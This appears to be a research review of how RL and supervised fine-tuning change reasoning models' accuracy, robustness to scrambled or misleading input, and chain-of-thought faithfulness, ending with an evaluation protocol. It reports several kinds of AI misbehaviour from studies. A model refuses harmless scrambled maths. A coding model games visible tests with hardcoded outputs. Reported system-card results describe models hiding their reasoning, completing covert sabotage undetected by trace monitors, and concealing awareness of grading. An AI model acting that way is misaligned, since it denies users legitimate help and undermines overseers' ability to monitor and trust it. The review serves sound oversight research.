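For RLVR, the gap is close to zero on most benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer measure generalisation, because having seen the test questions makes no difference. But the same figures could mean that RLVR generalises well to new questions of the same kind, which is what a developer wants. On HeadQA, for example, accuracy on unseen questions rose by 23 points.

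We can't tell from the OPG which reading is right. After RLVR on the MATH test questions themselves, the model still got a quarter of them wrong. RLVR can only reinforce answers the model already produces, so it is a poor way to memorise a test. SFT supplies the solutions directly, but here SFT on the training questions made the model less accurate on all three benchmarks. The large SFT gaps are therefore little evidence of how well successful SFT generalises.

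Contamination could also make the gap small, if Qwen2.5 saw both sets of questions in pre-training. Chen and colleagues rule this out because the trained models beat the starting model, but training can also raise a score by helping a model recall memorised answers. In their other experiment, the benefit of training faded on less similar problems. This suggests that RLVR generalises within the range of problems a benchmark covers, but that the benchmark can't show how far the gain extends beyond that range.

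### What an average hides

Chen and colleagues trained five more copies of the 7B model, each on MATH problems of a single difficulty level. Their average scores across all five levels were nearly identical, but their scores on the hardest level were not:

| Training level | Average accuracy | Accuracy on level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 78.6% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 56.5% |
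| 4 | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 80.1% | 64.0% |

The starting model also scored 52% on level 5. Training on that level raised this score by 12 points, but the model lost one point on each of levels 1 and 4 and gained only a little on the other two. The average gain across all levels was therefore about 3 points.

The range from 52% to 64% overstates the difference in ability because Chen and colleagues tested these models on the training problems for each level. The model that scored 64% had trained on the problems it was tested on, while the other four scored only 52% to 57%. On every level, the model trained on that level scored highest, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of practising hard problems from the benefit of having seen these particular ones.

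### Which gains survive a fair comparison?

On a small test, chance alone can produce a headline gain. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on it 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that a model's score could vary by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how varied the model's responses are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computer clusters changed scores by up to 8 points.

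Scores also depend on prompts and token limits. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template, and a low token limit stopped models before they reached an answer.

Hochlehnert et al. and Tu et al. each retested published models under more uniform conditions. All the models below except the first were trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The figures show percentage accuracy on AIME 2024. Tu et al. averaged 32 attempts per question. Hochlehnert et al. averaged ten runs, and ± shows the standard deviation between runs.

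| Model | Developers' score | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not listed | 31.2 | 28.7 ± 4.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 ± 4.6 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 ± 5.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 ± 6.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 | 48.1 | 45.6 | not tested |

Open-RS3's gain disappeared in both re-evaluations. STILL-3 was 6 points ahead of its starting model in one but level with it in the other. DeepScaleR kept a gain of 7 to 8 points and also beat its starting model by 6 to 8 points on AIME 2025. Nemotron kept its 14-point gain. Standard conditions didn't always lower scores. On AMC 2023, Nemotron scored 85.7%, compared with the 79.3% its developers reported.

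Tu and colleagues attribute part of the shrinkage to sampling budgets, noting that STILL-3's developers averaged 64 attempts. But averaging more attempts makes a score steadier without raising it. More attempts do raise a score when a single success counts as solving the question, so under that rule, a comparison is unfair if the trained model gets more attempts than its starting model. The drop for STILL-3 probably has another cause, such as different prompts or settings.

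Reinforcement learning produced more dependable gains when it started from a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It gained 7 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025, a difference they interpret as overfitting. Contamination is a plausible cause, since the starting model could complete a fifth of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones. But Oat-Zero also improved from 17.3% to 34.4% on Minerva, where the starting model could complete almost none of the questions. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although some of it may come from learning the expected answer format.

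The evidence of real improvement is stronger for DAPO-Qwen-32B. In Tu and colleagues' tests, it scored 37.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.2% for its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they gave Qwen2.5-32B only the first 80% of each question, it answered one of the 30 correctly, so there is little sign that it had memorised the questions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that gains from SFT on reasoning traces carried over to newer questions more consistently. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. But all six of their benchmarks test mathematical or quantitative reasoning, so they couldn't detect losses in programming and common sense like those Huan and colleagues found after SFT.

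A score can also rise because a model leaves fewer questions unanswered. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a related model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces left only 76. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.5%. A benchmark that counts a missing answer as wrong would still favour the fine-tuned model, because some of its extra attempts would be right.

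## Do the strongest current models show the same losses?

Most of the before-and-after evidence comes from fairly small open-weight models, because researchers can train them and test them at every stage. Larger commercial models have usually kept more of their accuracy when researchers scrambled a question or planted a mistake. Much less is public about how faithful their reasoning traces are. Outsiders can rarely test a commercial model from before fine-tuning, so they usually can't tell what fine-tuning changed.

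### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov and colleagues tested five open-weight and three commercial models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Their 13 changes to the text, published in April 2026, fall into four groups:

- Substitutions swap words or add redundant ones. "Let *p* be the least prime" becomes "Forbid *p* be the most antiprime", with a glossary that explains the swapped words.
- Interleaving mixes two problems line by line, word by word or character by character. The model must solve only the first.
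- Reversals change the order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word.
- Grids lay the text out along a path, such as a zigzag or the edge of a rectangle.

A short program can undo each change exactly, and a person could do it with pen and paper. The average fall in accuracy across all 13 changes varied widely:

| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
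| Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B (open-weight) | 53% |

All the models did fairly well on substitutions. The open-weight models did much worse on reversals and grids, and two of them scored 0% on tasks that break words into single characters. One of them has 70 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

Golikov and colleagues suggest that current open-weight designs and reinforcement learning methods cause a model's reasoning to overfit to ordinary formatting. Their experiment can't show this, because they didn't test any starting models. In addition, DeepSeek trained the 70-billion-parameter model by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so reinforcement learning of that model can't explain its failures.

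Claude Opus 4.6 lost accuracy mainly by refusing most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules. A refusal is a failure for someone who needs the answer, but it isn't evidence of bad reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that they rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. They might still refuse scrambled mathematics, because it is a different kind of request.

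### Does decoding count as reasoning?

For a scrambled problem, leaving lucky guesses aside,

accuracy = P(decodes the problem) × P(solves it | decoded)

Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary problems but decodes only half of the scrambled ones. It would score about 40% on the scrambled problems, even if its mathematical ability were unchanged.

Two of the grid tests show how much decoding can matter. Both write the problem along a snaking path, one across the rows and the other down and up the columns. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal path and 65% with the vertical one. Qwen3-30B fell from 16% to about 1%. Both versions contain the same mathematics, so the additional loss must come from the text's layout. The horizontal path keeps most words intact, at least in every other row, while the vertical path puts letters from different words next to each other,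 which breaks up the tokens familiar to the model.

The length limit probably matters too. Models could write up to 32,000 tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted any response that reached the limit as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle task and solved nothing, so many of its attempts may have been cut off. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the vertical path, so the limit is a less likely explanation there.

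Decoding requires simple reasoning, since the model has to apply one rule many times without error. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can follow an unfamiliar procedure and then solve a hard problem. It tests mathematical understanding poorly unless the researcher also checks the decoded text and counts the errors at each stage.

Golikov and colleagues avoided the decoding problem in a second experiment. They gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew. The commercial models lost less accuracy, but the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four because of the cost.

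The paper attributes the decline to the model's own earlier reasoning, which stays in its context and competes for attention. In the models it examined internally, the middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because attention to old text may be harmless. The decline may also occur because a model puts less work into each problem when it has several to solve. The experiment is still better evidence of a weakness in long reasoning than the scrambled-text test, because the model could read every problem normally.

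### False captions and requested mistakes

Zhao and colleagues compared their open-weight vision-language models with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commercial models lost less accuracy when a caption or an opening line of reasoning was wrong, and adding a disclaimer often brought their scores close to normal. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on every dataset. The commercial models' answers also matched their written reasoning more often.

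But they made some of the same mistakes. When the caption was false, they often noticed that the text and the image disagreed, but sometimes tried to reconcile them. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption. In their reasoning, the two Gemini models occasionally pointed out the conflict, then followed the image in some cases and the caption in others. When the opening was wrong, some responses included invented web addresses for images.

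The wrong-opening comparison is less fair than the caption comparison. Zhao and colleagues couldn't insert text into the commercial models' traces, so they put the wrong reasoning in the prompt and strongly insisted that the models start from it. They report that the models reliably did. But a model may check claims in a user's prompt, as GPT-5.1 often did in Han and colleagues' tests, while treating text in its own trace as work it has already done. Some of the commercial models' advantage may therefore come from this weaker test.

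The consistency result has a similar weakness. Companies often withhold a closed model's full reasoning trace, and a summary or an explanation written for the user could match the answer better than the hidden reasoning did.

How a study scores refusals also affects the comparison. Commercial models sometimes returned nothing or declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues excluded those responses from their accuracy figures, while Golikov and colleagues counted refusals as failures. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the others right, it scores 90% by the first method and 45% by the second. The difference between Claude's and Gemini's results in the scrambled-text benchmark would probably be much smaller if refusals were excluded.

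Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gap between open and closed models reflects a shortcoming in open-source reinforcement learning, not a limit of the task. The closed models' scores do show that better performance is possible. But those models may also differ from the open-weight ones in size, architecture, training data and every stage of training, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning causes the gap.

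### Wrong steps in a partial solution

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran the same test on 13 open and closed models. They put the first steps of a GSM8K solution in the prompt and asked the model to finish it. Each model received both a correct and a corrupted version of these steps, for 100 problems per type of corruption.

In the most damaging version, one calculation has the wrong result. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many from a friend, and then gives half of the total away. The total should be 56, but the partial solution has 54. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. The table shows percentage accuracy for 11 of the models.

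| Model | Parameters | Correct start | Wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98 | 69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 99 | 94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 99 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 99 | 92 |
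| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | undisclosed | 97 | 98 |

Gemma 3 4B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are only 3 points apart when the start is correct, but 60 points apart when it contains an error. A test that used only correct solutions would have missed almost all of that difference. The paper marks only two of the 13 changes as statistically significant, which can't be right for an ordinary comparison of two scores. Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 96% to 61% on 100 problems is far too large to be due to chance.

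Aravindan and Kejriwal measure robustness by dividing accuracy with the corrupted start by accuracy with the correct one. By their estimate, each tenfold increase in parameters adds 0.194 to this ratio when the error is a wrong calculation. But they had to guess the sizes of the closed models, assigning about 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o-mini and 500 billion to 2 trillion to the others. Among the open models above 100 billion, size makes no obvious difference. Llama 4 Scout lost 5 points, while Mistral Large, about six times as big, lost 8. Models with up to 8 billion parameters differ clearly from the much larger ones, but the two groups probably also had different training, and Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they didn't isolate the training method.

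Other corruptions lowered scores less. When the units changed in the middle of the solution, such as from minutes to seconds, models lost 9 points on average, and GPT-5.2 lost 8. Some questions don't specify a unit, though, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable. When the partial solution kept the correct equation but added that the problem's author believed a false one, models lost 3 points on average, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 17 and GPT-5.2 losing none. Leaving out steps lowered scores by 2 points on average, and adding irrelevant steps lowered them by less than 1.

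Models that reached the right answer differed in whether they pointed out the error they corrected. In one problem, the partial solution calculated 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large both used 33 instead and answered correctly. Gemini's response identified the 89 as a typo, while Mistral's included a general statement about correcting "any mistakes" but never identified this one.

These results may overstate how well large models handle mistakes in general. GSM8K problems are easy for them, so they can ignore the partial solution and start again. Jia and Mu's models, for example, recovered from altered traces on easy questions but not on hard ones. To find out whether the strongest models have the same weakness, researchers would need to plant errors in problems near the limit of what those models can solve.

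### What developers report about traces

Developers can read their models' full traces, but their published tests often concern oversight more than faithfulness. One such test measures whether a model can control what it writes in its trace. A model that does this well could hide its real reason for an action from anyone monitoring the trace.

OpenAI found that the reasoning models it studied struggled to control their reasoning traces, even when told they were being monitored. Larger models had more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company considers this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

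These findings are compatible, because a model can have more control than its predecessors and still have little. Neither finding measures faithfulness, because a model that can hide its reasons might not do so, and a model without that control can still leave out a cue that changed its answer, as many open-weight models do.

Some second-hand evidence of what the traces omit comes from an agency's summary (Digital Applied, 2026) of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the summary, in certain coding environments where the model had a high risk of gaming the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed signs that the model knew it was being graded. The model almost never mentioned this, and researchers could detect it only by examining its internal activity. The awareness seems to have affected how the model presented its work, for example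 with more hedging, but not the code itself. If the summary is accurate, this is a failure of disclosure in a leading model. It doesn't show that training caused the failure, and a signal inside a model is weaker evidence of influence than a change in its answer.

The same summary suggests that catching sabotage depends partly on what the trace contains. When a second model monitored the trace, Mythos 5 completed no sabotage undetected on the most realistic software test. When a short addition to the prompt stopped Mythos 5 from narrating its intentions, the rate of undetected sabotage rose to 9.2%.

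Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that their system card again covers control over the trace and awareness of being graded. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found the models communicate more clearly than earlier versions. Clearer writing isn't evidence of greater faithfulness, though.

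One result in the September system card resembles the fall in refusals that Shi and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, a difference within the margin of error. A count of right answers alone would have shown an improvement. But these are two separate releases, so the change can't be attributed to any particular stage of training.

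### What outsiders can't test

Even evaluators with early access may not be able to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. METR (2026), an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. It could send the model questions and had some information from Anthropic. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but this compares two separate releases. METR had much more internal information for a later assessment of Anthropic's research, so companies can give outsiders deeper access.

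Even when the starting model is unavailable, a high score on altered questions limits how much robustness fine-tuning can have removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 99 of the 100 problems that contained a wrong calculation. Its starting model could have solved at most all 100, so fine-tuning lowered the score by at most 1 point. For GPT-5.2, which solved 92, the limit is 8 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 65% on the vertical grid, the limit is 35 points, which is too large to rule out a serious loss. The scores are also compatible with a large improvement, because the starting models may have done much worse.

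A similar calculation is impossible for faithfulness if the full trace is hidden. Anthropic saves snapshots of its models during training, so it could run the same faithfulness tests on several snapshots. But the results in its September system card come from the final snapshots unless otherwise stated.

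## Can training keep accuracy, robustness and faithfulness together?

If a different reward or better examples can protect robustness and faithfulness without lowering accuracy, the losses come from particular training methods rather than from learning to reason. Loss masking preserved some models' traces during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and unanswerable training questions restored some models' refusals, but each change lowered accuracy somewhat. Other researchers have tried to train models to resist misleading text, or to write traces that match, support or influence their answers.

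A model can learn to score higher on the measure that training rewards without acquiring the property it is meant to measure. A higher score therefore isn't enough to show that a remedy works, and a test that played no part in training gives stronger evidence.

### Training with true and false hints

In one set of training runs, Zhao and colleagues added hints to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Each hint was either a caption or an opening to the reasoning trace, and it could be true or false. Each question had a 10% chance of getting each of these four kinds of hint. They included true hints because a model that saw only false ones could learn to reject every hint without looking at the image.

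The model trained with hints was about as accurate on unaltered questions as one trained without them. It was almost as accurate when given false captions, while the other model became much less accurate. The hints helped less when the false text came at the start of the reasoning trace, although training had included as many false openings as false captions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models can disregard a caption as extra context but strongly tend to continue reasoning that has already begun.

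In one trace, the caption falsely claimed that some books were closer to a set of shelves than a lamp was. The model ignored the caption, described where each object was, and correctly chose the lamp. In other traces, though, its supposed description of the image only paraphrased the false caption.

These results show that accuracy can improve without leaving a model as easy to mislead with captions. But the test captions had the same form as the training captions, so the results don't show whether the model would resist other kinds of misleading text. Consistency between traces and answers still declined during training.

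### Rewarding consistency

Zhao and colleagues then changed the reward so that a right answer earned credit only if a Qwen3 model judged that the trace agreed with it. A response that counted one curtain in its trace but correctly answered "two" would no longer earn that credit.

This largely restored consistency. On unaltered questions, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent was generally higher than with the ordinary reward. The earlier decline was therefore not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

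A Qwen3 model judged consistency in both training and testing, so the models may have learned to produce responses that this judge rates as consistent, whether or not they are. People and other models had largely agreed with the judge's verdicts, but that check used responses from the published models, not from models trained on those verdicts.

Misleading text provides a more independent test, and here the new reward did harm by making models rely too much on false captions. A model can repeat a false caption in its trace, give the answer the caption suggests, and still be perfectly consistent.

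### Why the two remedies failed together

Training with hints had improved robustness and the new reward had improved consistency, so Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods. Training became unstable, and the model often ended up copying whatever hint it received.

One image showed carrot sticks, but the caption called them celery sticks. The model trained with hints alone described "orange, cylindrical items" and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both remedies wrote a one-sentence trace that repeated the caption, then answered "celery sticks".

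The table shows how the combined reward could encourage copying. It assumes that the model can see the right answer in the image.

| Response | True hint, either reward | False hint, accuracy reward | False hint, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the hint in the trace and the answer | Credit | No credit | No credit |
| Follows the hint in the trace but answers from the image | Credit | Credit | No credit |
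| Describes the image afresh and answers from it | Credit | Credit | Credit |

Suppose a question contains a false hint. Six of the model's eight attempts copy the hint, and the other two follow it in the trace but give the right answer. With the accuracy reward, the two right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the six copies get −0.58, so training discourages copying.

With the combined reward, the two right answers lose their credit because they contradict their traces. All eight attempts then earn only the 0.1 for correct format, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Copying still earns full credit on questions with true hints, so training reinforces copying, and questions with false hints no longer counteract this.

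Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. They conclude that the combination can work only if the starting model can already tell sound hints from unsound ones. Reinforcement learning needs at least a few good responses to reinforce, so another approach is to first teach the model to produce them.

### Expert traces before reinforcement learning

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) had little success in an early attempt to teach faithful traces. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they scored a model's own traces with a version of the truncation test and fine-tuned the model on high-scoring ones. They also tried putting such traces in the prompt and editing the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning and prompting improved faithfulness only marginally, and the gains didn't carry over across datasets. Editing helped even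 less.

Yu and colleagues had better results with traces from a stronger model. They used the eight ReasoningGym tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had left both Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) and Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) close to zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote step-by-step solutions, as if teaching a student. Qwen2.5-3B learned to reproduce the traces but not the final answers, then went through RLVR. These are the approximate averages at the end:

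| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

On these tasks, even two examples clearly improved the traces. The larger sets also raised final accuracy, from about 30% to roughly 50–63%.

The reward included neither CIR nor SR. But o3-mini was prompted to write steps that would let a checker reach the same answer, which is close to what SR measures, so the rise in SR comes partly from the training examples. The rise in CIR is more independent evidence, because the prompt didn't call for traces that would influence another model's answers.

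The method needs a stronger model that can already solve the task. The extra accuracy may come from learning better ways to solve these puzzles rather than from greater faithfulness. Yu and colleagues selected tasks where ordinary training had failed, so the benefit may be smaller on tasks where ordinary training works well.

### Rewarding CIR and SR directly

Yu and colleagues also tried to improve traces without expert examples, by adding one of their two measures to the reward:

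reward = task score + weight × CIR or SR

A weight of 1 gave the best results. The task score runs from 0 to 1, so with SR in the reward at this weight, a completely wrong answer after a sufficient trace gets the same reward as a right answer after an insufficient one. Even so, final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR, while CIR and SR both rose.

A model could score well on either measure without reasoning well. It could raise CIR by writing filler and giving the answer only in the last few words, because cutting the trace short would then change its prediction. It could raise SR by copying the question into the trace.

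Two results suggest that the models did more than this. Training that rewarded only one measure generally improved the other too. SR also rose under the stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, so restating the question can't explain the whole gain.

The traces were still unreliable, because neither measure checks the calculations. A model trained with CIR in the reward was asked to count the 1s in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote out a binary number with eight 1s, then gave the count as 16. The correct count is 17. On another puzzle, a model trained with SR in the reward calculated that each of two options required 10 swaps, then gave the minimum as −1.

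Yu and colleagues repeated the CIR training with three more random seeds and a weight of 0.8. Accuracy rose more slowly at first than with ordinary RLVR but ended at about the same level. They couldn't afford to repeat the SR training, because another company's model had to score every attempt. The added rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model's initial accuracy was near zero, since these rewards give no information about how to solve a task.

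These experiments are good evidence that a model can be both accurate and faithful in these two ways on puzzles. They don't test whether the models resist misleading text, and a model whose answers depend more on its trace might be easier to mislead with a false opening.

### Checking steps against evidence

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for using the right evidence. Models received several documents and a question that required facts from more than one. For some questions, the documents lacked a necessary fact, and the right response was "I don't know".

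One question asks when the original artist of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died. The required facts are that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. During training, another model checks whether each step of the trace relies only on required facts. A true but unnecessary statement, such as the name of Mercury's band, would fail the check.

Unlike ordinary GRPO, this method selects which steps of an attempt to train on. If the attempt has a positive advantage, the method reinforces only the steps that pass the check, and if the advantage is negative, it penalises only the steps that fail. Training therefore doesn't reinforce irrelevant reasoning that precedes a lucky guess, or penalise sound steps that precede a final mistake.

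The reward also discourages guessing. Let *x* be the share of questions the starting model gets right and *y* the share it gets wrong:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, or "I don't know" to an unanswerable question | +*y* |
| "I don't know" to an answerable question | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −*x* |

If a question is answerable, answering beats refusing only when the chance of being right is above *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*). Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 59.2% of questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions. With those figures, the threshold is about 78%.

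Gui and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO and with TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right response, 0 for an unnecessary refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows averages over three question sets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The remaining responses are unnecessary refusals.

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 82.2% | 9.3% |
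| FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% |

FaithRL halved GRPO's rate of wrong answers with almost no loss of accuracy on average. But on MuSiQue itself, it scored lower than GRPO (75.7% against 79.4%). The result depends on combining the step check with the new reward, since each lowered average accuracy when used alone.

The share of faithful steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but did not improve meaningfully with GRPO or TruthRL. The training directly enforced this property, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The measure also tests whether evidence supports the steps, not whether the steps determine the answer, so a model could choose an answer first and then write a well-supported trace.

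For a more independent test, Gui and colleagues gave the models mathematics problems and had a language model compare their steps with worked solutions. The share of faithful steps was 6.5 points higher with FaithRL than with GRPO, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500, and accuracy was 10.8 points higher. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to a different subject. But the GRPO model had also trained on document questions, so the comparison doesn't show that FaithRL made the starting model better at mathematics.

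The method used less than 15% more computing than GRPO. A greater limitation is that it needs training questions with known evidence, which most datasets don't provide.

### Practice with flawed reasoning

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, trained Qwen3-4B to recover from a flawed first step. They used GPT-4o-mini to write a first step with one mistake for a MATH problem, and Qwen3-4B had to continue from it. One such step for a geometry problem gives each angle of a regular *n*-sided polygon as 180*n* ÷ (*n* − 2) degrees instead of 180(*n* − 2) ÷ *n*.

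Some models trained on calculation errors, some on reasoning errors such as a misapplied rule, and some on a mixture. The comparison model had the same reinforcement learning on the same problems, but without flawed steps. All the models earned a reward only for the right final answer. The test used 100 new problems, with and without a flawed first step:

| Model | Unaltered | Flawed first step | Gap |
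|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41% | 19% | 22 points |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% | 16 points |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% | 15 points |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% | 17 points |

Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the gap in accuracy between unaltered and flawed problems, though the model solved only one fewer flawed problem than the starting model. A model trained on both kinds of error was as accurate on unaltered problems as the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it solved five more flawed ones. Its gap was still wider than the starting model's.

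Amjith and colleagues call the improvement substantial but acknowledge that the error bars overlap too much for strong conclusions. Each score on the flawed problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of five questions could easily be due to chance.

The test also used the same kind of flawed steps as training. The study scored only final answers, so it can't show whether the model pointed out the mistakes or silently overrode them.

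### Changing which tokens teach the model

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* keeps the same reward but changes how the model learns from it. In ordinary training, the prompt, the trace and the answer all contribute to the update. In the most successful variant, CoT Gradient, only the tokens in the trace contribute directly. This change aims to prevent the model from learning to get from the prompt to the answer without using the trace.

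In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them. With CoT Gradient, it mentioned the guesses much more often and got more answers right when the guess was wrong.

In the second, Gemma 3 4B repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. It often cheated by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the program. With every training method, it eventually passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The model almost never revealed this strategy in its trace after ordinary training, but did so much more often after CoT Gradient. A person reading the traces could therefore catch more of the cheating, although CoT Gradient did not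 stop it.

In the strongest test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems without hints, then evaluated on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints. Ordinary training had made this model disclose such hints less and less often. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed stable, and the rate of implicit mention, a looser measure, rose to about 90%. Accuracy without hints and the rate of following wrong hints were similar with both methods.

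The looser measure may exaggerate the benefit. In the arithmetic experiment, a trace counted as mentioning the guess if it contained the same number, so a trace that only stated the wrong answer would pass. If the researchers used the same rule here, some of the 90% may not be real disclosure. The result for explicit acknowledgement doesn't have this problem.

The model had never seen hints during training, so it couldn't have learned a rule about mentioning them. That makes the result better evidence of a general improvement than a higher score on a rewarded measure would be. The model became better at disclosing hints, but it was no harder to mislead.

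### Which trade-offs disappeared?

Training doesn't have to trade faithfulness for accuracy. The trade-off disappeared on ReasoningGym puzzles when training rewarded CIR or SR, and on mathematics problems when it used CoT Gradient. In both cases, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training, and faithfulness improved on a measure that training hadn't rewarded. However, each result covers only some aspects of faithfulness, and CoT Gradient preserved disclosure but didn't raise it above the starting model's level.

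Accuracy and robustness were also compatible on spatial questions with false captions and, in models trained with FaithRL, on questions about documents that sometimes lacked the answer. The evidence from flawed mathematical reasoning is too weak to show whether they are compatible there.

Getting all three together is harder. CoT Gradient did best on the arithmetic problems, where it improved disclosure and resistance to wrong hints without apparently reducing accuracy, but the model had only 1 billion parameters and had trained on the same kind of hint. On the spatial questions, no method made the vision-language model both robust and consistent when its trace began with false reasoning. To be both, the model would have to point out the error and then answer from the image, and it did not learn to do that reliably with any of the rewards Zhao and colleagues tried.

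## What should an evaluation report to expose these losses?

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy, robustness and consistency in the same training runs, so they could see that their remedies improved one property but worsened another. Most evaluations measure only accuracy. Tests for the other properties already exist, so exposing these losses mainly requires running them on the same models and questions and reporting the results side by side.

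### The protocol

1. Test the starting model and several checkpoints with the same prompts, token limits and number of attempts. Without the starting model, nobody can tell a new weakness from an old one. The checkpoints show when a loss begins, so a developer may be able to stop earlier and keep most of the gain.
2. Repeat the training with at least three seeds, because a change that appears in one run may not appear in the next.
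3. Pair each clean question with altered versions of the same question. If the two sets contain different questions, a difference in difficulty can look like brittleness.
4. Report clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the change in the gap, to show whether there is an absolute loss, a widened gap or both.
5. Report the share of all responses that are both correct and consistent. A model can raise its consistency alone by giving wrong answers that match wrong traces.
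6. Add a test of causal dependence, such as cutting each trace in half, because a consistent trace may have had no influence on the answer.
7. Count missing traces, refusals and truncated outputs separately. They have different causes and remedies, and a single accuracy figure hides all of them.

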